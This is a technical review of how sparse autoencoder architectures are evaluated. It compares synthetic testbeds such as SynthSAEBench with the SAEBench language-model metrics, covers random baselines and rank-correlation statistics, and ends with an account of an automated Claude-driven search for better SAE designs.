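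An SAE can miss over 90% of the features and still reconstruct well because some features are much more common than others. With these probabilities, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–60% of all activity, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE that learned the common features could get most of the way to 71% and approximate the rest.

TopK's success when all features were equally common is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. But BatchTopK differs only in sharing that limit across a batch. With TopK's weights, it should have reconstructed inputs about as well as TopK did. Poor training may therefore explain BatchTopK's failure better than its architecture does.

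The same paper provides some support for this in a further test on SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic data and measured the average similarity between features and their best matches:

| Architecture | Similarity, L0 20 | Similarity, L0 100 | Explained variance, L0 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 |
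| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 |

BatchTopK reconstructed much worse than TopK, although it could have used the same weights. Matryoshka came last on recovery, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first at an L0 of 25. They did not test plain TopK, and their results also gave BatchTopK a slightly higher MCC than Matryoshka at an L0 of 20. But they did not find JumpReLU clearly ahead of both. A testbed ranking can evidently depend on who trains the SAEs, since the two papers disagree despite using the same dataset. The disagreement must come from the training settings, the L0 or the score.

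### Why the recovery figures differ so much

The two papers measure recovery differently, which explains much of the gap between the 7–9% recovery rate and the MCC of 0.6 to 0.8 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reported.

MCC on SynthSAEBench averages over matched pairs only. An SAE with 4,096 latents can match at most 4,096 of the 16,384 features, and the remaining 12,288 don't lower its score. If they counted as zeros, Matryoshka's score would fall from 0.793 to 0.198. Korznikov and colleagues gave the SAE as many latents as there were features and counted every feature. They also reported the share of features whose similarity to a latent was above a cut-off, so a similarity of 0.75 counts as a failure, while in MCC it contributes 0.75 to the average.

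Their data also contain far rarer features than SynthSAEBench, where the lowest basic firing probability is 0.0005. About half of the features in their variable version are rarer than that. The rarest would appear only about three times in a million inputs, so learning them would do little to reduce an SAE's training loss.

Superposition is also more severe. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's closest neighbour typically has a similarity of about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Active features also interfere more with each other. If all 20 have similar strengths, an encoder reading along one feature's direction picks up a random error from the other 19 of about 0.44 times that feature's strength. In SynthSAEBench, with 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the error is about 0.2 times.

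The task was still possible, since TopK recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder than in their independent data. They may be right about correlations, but their features also overlap more and are rarer than those in SynthSAEBench, and nobody knows which levels of overlap and rarity are closer to a language model's. The safe conclusion is that an autoencoder that explains about 70% of the variance could have recovered almost any share of the features.

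### Partly random SAEs on language models

Korznikov and colleagues could not count recovered features on real activations, so they compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs they had prevented from learning fully. In a frozen decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at random values and only the encoder learns. In a frozen encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn. In a soft-frozen SAE, the decoder directions can move but must each keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. If a metric measures whether an SAE has learned real features, ordinary SAEs should score much higher on it than any of these three.

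They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The scores for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160, were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
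| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs and that good scores on current metrics do not establish that an SAE's features are meaningful.

Saying that the baselines match ordinary SAEs overstates the full results. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each metric (the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for RAVEL), but no single baseline comes close to ordinary SAEs on every metric. Across both models, three layers and two architectures, ordinary SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds per version, some of the remaining comparisons may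 have lacked the power to detect a difference.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. For the frozen decoder in the table, the researchers drew directions with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions already reflect the data. A soft-frozen direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. If it starts perpendicular to a feature, it can reach a similarity of 0.6 to it, which is about the MCC of a ReLU SAE on SynthSAEBench. The researchers calculate that a real feature has almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any random starting direction. This rules out only a full match, and a partial match may be enough to score well.

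A stricter version of the test addresses part of this objection. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting point, which limited its similarity to any feature perpendicular to that starting point to about 0.31. The RAVEL score was still 0.681, and the score for probing with one latent was 0.637. RAVEL's trained mask can choose among some 74,000 latents, and this supervised step may account for much of the RAVEL score whatever directions the latents have.

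Chanin's control with random weights fits these results. It scored 0.744 on probing with five latents, close to the frozen encoder SAE's 0.731, and ordinary SAEs scored more than 0.1 higher than both. But on RAVEL his control scored 0.291 and the frozen encoder SAE scored 0.641, probably because the latter had a trained decoder. His audit cites the random baselines as complementary to its own findings.

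The baselines show how little of a score may be due to good latents. On probing with one latent, the ordinary SAE beat the frozen decoder by 0.029, less than the 0.035 that Chanin's threshold requires for a single pair of evaluations. If that metric can barely separate learned directions from random ones, it is unlikely to separate two good architectures in one run. But a metric that gives a random baseline a high score can still rank trained SAEs correctly.

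TopK recovered far more features than its rivals on synthetic data, but this result did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions were as competitive as those of the other architectures. Korznikov and colleagues call the synthetic advantage an artefact of the simplified setting. However, their experiment shows only that TopK had no advantage on the metrics they used on Gemma-2-2B. If those metrics are as insensitive as they argue, TopK could have better latents there without scoring higher.

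Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a rejection of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new architecture also train all three baselines, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each metric separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training a candidate and its baselines would take about 48 hours, or six days with three seeds.

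## The rankings side by side

Noise limits how closely language-model rankings can agree with testbed rankings, but a more basic limit is that few studies tested the same architectures. The table below covers the main comparisons, leaving out the toy datasets, most of which involved only two or three SAEs.

| Setting | ReLU | Gated | P-annealed | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka | Matching pursuit |
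|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench, original study | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Synthetic tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Chess and Othello, 2024 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
| Chess, Bussmann and colleagues | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Othello, Cao and colleagues | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| **Language models:** SAEBench | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
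| **Language models:** Chanin's matching pursuit post | | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |

SAEBench tested every architecture here except matching pursuit, but it shares at most five with any testbed. The later chess and Othello comparisons each share five, but their published results don't give a clear order. That leaves the original SynthSAEBench study, which shares four, and the 2024 board-game study, which shares three. Those two studies have only ReLU in common, so their rankings can't be checked against each other.

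### SynthSAEBench and SAEBench

The table below ranks the four architectures that appear in both benchmarks. The SynthSAEBench rows use an L0 of 25, and the loss-recovered row uses an L0 below 100.

| Score | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Explained variance, SynthSAEBench | JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU |
| Loss recovered, SAEBench | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, ReLU |
| MCC, SynthSAEBench | Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, ReLU |
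| Latent F1, SynthSAEBench | Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU (tied), ReLU |
| Absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, SAEBench | Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU (about level), ReLU |

The papers do not report correlations between these orders. The values below come from simple arithmetic on the published orders. If $d_i$ is the difference between an architecture's two ranks and $n$ is the number of architectures, the Spearman correlation is

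$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

BatchTopK and JumpReLU swap places between the two reconstruction rankings, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Tied architectures each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and in those cases the correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks.

| SynthSAEBench score | Correlation with loss recovered | Correlation with the four latent metrics |
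|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| MCC | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Latent F1 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The benchmarks agree well when both scores measure reconstruction or both measure the quality of latents, and poorly otherwise. Someone who chose an SAE by its explained variance on SynthSAEBench would have picked JumpReLU, which doesn't lead on any SAEBench metric where the ranking is clear.

The perfect correlation for latent F1 depends on only two facts, that Matryoshka ranks first and ReLU ranks last. A random order of four architectures would get both right one time in twelve. BatchTopK and JumpReLU work almost identically after training, so the comparison effectively involves three designs. If we set ReLU aside because most researchers already expected it to lose, a random guess between the remaining two designs would pick the leader half the time.

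The agreement also depends on the L0 and the language model. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK has the best MCC on SynthSAEBench, slightly ahead of Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their synthetic activations the same average length as Pythia-160M's, and both have 768 dimensions. But Matryoshka led on SCR only on the wider Gemma-2-2B, not on Pythia-160M, so the synthetic ranking fits the model whose activations are less similar in size to the synthetic ones.

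We can include matching pursuit in the comparison only by combining two sets of results. In Chanin's post, it explained more variance on Gemma-2-2B than BatchTopK, which had the highest loss recovered in SAEBench. Placing matching pursuit first gives a language-model order of matching pursuit, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and ReLU. The SynthSAEBench order for explained variance differs by one swap, so the correlation is 0.9. This assumes that explained variance and loss recovered would rank the SAEs in the same order, and that the differences in training between the two studies don't matter.

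The comparison is even more limited for the latent metrics. Matching pursuit did worse than BatchTopK and Matryoshka on probing and absorption, but neither language-model comparison includes both matching pursuit and ReLU, so either could be last. Depending on which is last, the correlation is 0.89 or 1.00 with latent F1 and 0.87 or 0.97 with MCC.

The results also depend on who trained the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ranked feature recovery on the same SynthSAEBench data at an L0 of 20 and found TopK first, followed by JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. This ranking has a correlation of -0.77 with SAEBench's latent metrics. For the three architectures that both teams tested, it is the exact reverse of the MCC ranking that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at an L0 of 25. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison is probably fairer because they tuned their settings on this dataset, but a researcher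 testing a new architecture won't always know whether the tuning is good enough.

### Board games and SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 board-game study and SAEBench both evaluate ReLU, gated and p-annealed SAEs. In chess, the gated SAE ranked first on loss recovered, followed by p-annealed and then ReLU. The order is the same in SAEBench on Gemma-2-2B, so the rank correlation across the three is 1.

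Gated and p-annealed SAEs tied on coverage, ahead of ReLU SAEs. Absorption is probably the closest language-model metric, because both scores fall when a latent doesn't activate on some appearances of its feature. In SAEBench, p-annealed SAEs beat gated ones on absorption, and both beat ReLU. The rank correlation is 0.87 rather than 1 because of the tie on coverage.

These high values are weak evidence, because three architectures have only six possible orders and perfect agreement would arise by chance one time in six. When two of the three tie for first, only last place is left to predict, and a guess would be right one time in three.

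The later chess comparison is a harder test because it includes TopK and Matryoshka. Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka about level with the other architectures up to an L0 of 150, but in SAEBench it has a large lead on absorption over much of that range. A rank correlation would mean little because the chess scores are nearly tied. Someone who relied on them would have seen no reason to try Matryoshka on a language model, and so would have missed the largest difference between architectures that SAEBench found.

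### What a handful of architectures can show

A rank correlation is usually judged by its two-sided p-value, the share of random orders that would produce a correlation at least as far from zero. Five architectures can be ranked in 120 orders. One order matches a given ranking exactly, and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Reversing these five orders gives correlations of −1 and −0.9, which are also at least as far from zero. The p-value for a correlation of 0.9 is therefore 10/120, or 0.083, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

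| Shared architectures | Possible orders | Chance of perfect agreement | Correlation after one swap of neighbours | Two-sided p after one swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 24 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 in 120 | 0.90 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 1 in 5,040 | 0.96 | 0.003 |

With four architectures, even perfect agreement between two rankings has a two-sided p-value of 0.083. The agreement of 0.8 between the reconstruction rankings on SynthSAEBench and SAEBench has a p-value of 0.33. These p-values don't show that the rankings fail to transfer, because four architectures are too few to distinguish near-perfect agreement from almost none.

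More seeds, more values of L0 or more training data would make each architecture's score more precise, but would not add architectures to the comparison. More metrics would not help much either, because Matryoshka's wins on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL come from the same SAEs and so are not independent. Testing more metrics also makes it more likely that one will show a high correlation by chance. The table above has six correlations, and reporting only the 1.00 would overstate the evidence.

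The original SynthSAEBench study covers all seven of SAEBench's architectures except gated, p-annealed and TopK SAEs. Adding five seeds of each would take only about five hours on one GPU, at 20 minutes per SAE, plus tuning time. With seven shared architectures, a correlation of about 0.79 would be significant at the 5% level. The noise in SAEBench's scores would still lower the correlation, and the near-ties in the middle of its rankings would remain.

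### Five matches with known results

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso base their claim of transfer on five findings from language models that also appear on SynthSAEBench, rather than on a rank correlation. How much each finding supports the claim depends partly on whether researchers knew it before the benchmark existed and whether it concerns the ranking of architectures.

| Finding | Earlier evidence from language models | Concerns an order? |
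|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka has good latents but poor reconstruction | Bussmann and colleagues; Karvonen and colleagues | Yes |
| Matching pursuit has good reconstruction but poor latents | Chanin's matching pursuit post | Yes |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally | the papers that introduced them | Yes, a tie |
| SAEs detect concepts less well than supervised probes | Kantamneni and colleagues | No |
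| Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision | the 2024 absorption study | No |

All five were known, and the paper's abstract describes them as "known LLM SAE phenomena" that the benchmark reproduces. A match with a known result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because designers can adjust a generator, even without meaning to, until its results look right. This generator has more than a dozen settings, including the number and depth of the trees and the range of firing probabilities. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted a benchmark large enough to produce "realistic SAE training dynamics", which is sensible but made resemblance to existing results part of the design.

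Their ablations partly address this concern. The results for Matryoshka and matching pursuit held across most changes to the data, so they don't depend on one particular combination of settings.

The tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU would probably appear on almost any dataset, realistic or not, because the trained SAEs are so similar. It also required some retuning of JumpReLU. The match with language models is also inexact. On loss recovered at an L0 below 100, Karvonen and colleagues describe the architectures as clearly separated, with BatchTopK first and JumpReLU third.

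The two general weaknesses are also easy to reproduce, and many unrealistic testbeds would show them, although a testbed that didn't would be suspect. The first is that SAEs lose to probes, which is expected because the probes are trained on the correct labels and the SAEs never see them. Board-game SAEs lose to probes too. The second is that when more latents fire, each tends to catch more of its feature's appearances but also to fire more often by mistake.

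Matryoshka's result is better evidence because a synthetic dataset could easily have given a different one. SynthSAEBench includes both the hierarchies that suit Matryoshka's nested losses and the correlations that cause hedging, so a win wasn't guaranteed. However, the most common features all belong to these hierarchies, and Matryoshka had an auxiliary loss that the SAEBench version lacked.

Chanin already knew that matching pursuit did poorly on Gemma-2-2B, so its low F1 on SynthSAEBench was not a prediction. But the synthetic experiments produced a new explanation that can be tested on language models. If matching pursuit reconstructs well by exploiting overlaps between features, its advantage in explained variance should shrink on models where features overlap less. The most obvious way to vary the overlap is to compare several language models of different widths. This would be difficult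 because a wider model may also represent more features, but it could show that the explanation is wrong.

### Benchmarks that support each other

The case for SynthSAEBench and the case against some SAEBench metrics partly depend on each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support SynthSAEBench by pointing out that Matryoshka does well on both benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* judges SAEBench's metrics by whether they agree with true feature recovery on SynthSAEBench. If the synthetic data are unrealistic, neither comparison would necessarily reveal it.

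If real features form far fewer hierarchies than the synthetic ones, for example, Matryoshka would score too well on SynthSAEBench. A metric that favoured Matryoshka for some irrelevant reason would then correlate with true recovery on the synthetic SAEs and appear valid. If the same metric favoured Matryoshka on Gemma-2-2B, that would look like evidence that SynthSAEBench is realistic, even though the metric was invalid and the benchmark unrealistic.

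The audit recommended dropping SCR and TPP, two of the five SAEBench metrics on which Matryoshka leads. That would leave absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and Matryoshka's lead on sparse probing is small. Anyone who accepts the recommendation therefore has less reason to cite SAEBench in support of SynthSAEBench.

Some of the same people also worked on both the ground-truth testbeds and the language model evaluations. Chanin wrote the audit and the matching pursuit post, co-wrote SynthSAEBench, and helped implement SAEBench's absorption metric. This overlap is common in a small field and doesn't make the results wrong, but the agreement comes from fewer independent sources than there are papers. Korznikov and colleagues, the only outside team to publish an architecture ranking on SynthSAEBench, got a different order.

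Some of the evidence comes directly from language models and doesn't rely on synthetic data. SCR and TPP scores fell during training for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction error is as easy to measure on a language model as on a testbed, so it can be compared directly. The absorption study also used language models. This evidence doesn't establish which overall ranking of architectures is right, and the audit acknowledges that a metric can pass all its checks and still be wrong on language models.

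### Methods carried from a testbed to a language model

The best evidence for transfer would come from forward tests, in which researchers choose or tune a method on a testbed before trying it on a language model. Researchers have run a few of these, though most were not meant to evaluate the testbed.

| Method | Result on the testbed | Later result on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| P-annealing | better coverage than ReLU, about level with gated | better than ReLU; better than gated on absorption, worse on loss recovered |
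| Matryoshka | less absorption than ReLU on a tree of 20 features | about a tenth of BatchTopK's absorption |
| Matching pursuit | captured hierarchies that other SAEs missed | more absorption than BatchTopK |
| Sparse coding | best recovery of 16 synthetic features | no better than a plain SAE on GPT-2 Small |
| Correcting encoder (SynthSAEBench) | helped raise latent F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 | seemed to break at its best setting |

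P-annealing is the clearest case of board-game results carrying over to language models. Karvonen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and evaluated it on chess and Othello. The following year, it beat ReLU on five metrics in SAEBench. This wasn't quite a clean test, since several of the researchers had also explored toy problems and natural language while developing their ideas. The claim that p-annealed SAEs perform on par with gated ones held up less well. At an L0 between 100 and 500, gated SAEs reconstructed about as well as the leading architectures, while p-annealed and ReLU SAEs did worse.

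Whether p-annealing passes also depends on the SAEBench release. It would have failed on absorption in the first release, before the researchers retrained the ReLU SAEs. A forward test can give the wrong result if the baseline on the language model is poor.

The Matryoshka toy model correctly predicted less absorption. This may be because the absorption study had already found the problem in language-model SAEs, and the researchers used the toy model to isolate its cause and test a remedy. The matching pursuit experiments also used hierarchical data, but their promising results did not carry over to absorption on Gemma-2-2B. Hierarchical data is evidently not enough to make a toy model a reliable guide to language models.

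### Automated research on SynthSAEBench

*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes the most direct forward test since SynthSAEBench appeared in February 2026, an automated search that raised latent F1 to the level of the supervised probes. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained SAEs and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally edited a list of ideas to try.

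Besides a falling $k$ and an encoder that corrects its first estimate, the final version had three further changes to the Matryoshka SAE:

- **Partly separate nested losses.** The first 128 latents learn from their own reconstruction error and from that of the full SAE, but not from the errors of the prefixes in between.
- **Sorting by frequency.** Training sorts the latents by how often they fire before it applies the nested losses. A late latent that happens to learn a common feature can then move to an early prefix instead of having to unlearn it.
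- **More weight on hard inputs.** The loss gives more weight to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.

The weighting of hard inputs uses a tilted loss. If $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on input $i$ in a batch of $N$, the tilted version is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\Big)$$

Each input's influence on training is proportional to $e^{tL_i}$, where $L_i$ is the input's loss. Claude settled on a $t$ of about 0.002, which gives an input about 22% more weight than one whose loss is 100 lower. Chanin describes the resulting improvement as fairly minor.

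The correcting encoder adapts LISTA, a method for approximating a slower search for sparse codes. After the first estimate, the SAE encodes the remaining error with the same weights and adds a fraction of the result to the estimate. In the example with three directions 120 degrees apart, an ordinary encoder applied to $d_1 + d_2$ gives the first two latents strengths of 0.5 instead of 1. The remaining error is half the input, and encoding it gives 0.25 for each latent. Adding 0.3 of that, the fraction that worked best on SynthSAEBench, raises both strengths to 0.575. This is still far from 1, but latent F1 depends only on which latents fire, so a small correction could help if it changes that.

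On language models, 0.3 was also the fraction at which the encoder seemed to break, and the results with smaller fractions were unclear. Metrics often conflicted, with TPP rising while SCR fell, for example. Chanin considers sorting by frequency almost certainly an improvement but has not proved it. Lowering $k$ during training has the best independent support, because a commenter pointed out that Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama models, had already used it. Since the technique was already known, its success on the testbed is little evidence of whether the testbed can find new ones.

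So far, one testbed result has apparently failed to carry over to language models, and several cases are unresolved. The failure concerns a particular setting as much as the idea itself. JumpReLU had a similar problem in the opposite direction, since settings recommended for language models left many dead latents on SynthSAEBench. Even a sound method may need different settings for different kinds of data.

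In the comments on the post, one researcher warned that automated searches like this often select changes that score well by chance, because a model can try far more ideas than a person and keep whichever scores best. Chanin agreed that this was probably happening to some extent. But random variation between training runs can't explain much of the gain on SynthSAEBench, because F1 rose by 0.09 and its standard deviation across seeds is below 0.005. The greater risk is that the search found changes that suit this particular set of features, and running more seeds on the same data would not reveal that.

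A second search supports that concern. Another commenter had run a group of Claude agents on the same task and reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method. It works on an SAE after training. For each active latent, it calculates how strongly that latent should fire given all the others,

$$s_i = f_i + d_i^\top (x - \hat{x})$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's unit-length direction, and switches the latent off if $s_i$ is below a threshold. This removes latents that fired only because their directions overlap with those of features that other latents already cover. Two searches thus found different ways to a very high score, and the score alone can't tell us which would work better on a language model. The commenter had not tested the method on one either, although it would be fairly cheap to try because it requires no new training.

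These questions remain open because evaluating SAEs on language models is expensive. Chanin estimates that a proper evaluation of one architecture change can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. A modest design would compare the old and new versions at three values of L0 with three seeds each, for a total of 18 SAEs. Training alone would take nine days on one GPU, at the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed. The same 18 SAEs would take about six hours on SynthSAEBench.

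Chanin's next step was to build a set of synthetic models with different properties, so that a change would have to work on more than one. Keeping some out of the search would show whether an improvement depends on the details of SynthSAEBench-16k. Testing on the set would also reduce the number of ideas that need an expensive trial on a language model, though any weakness that all the synthetic models share would go unnoticed until that trial.
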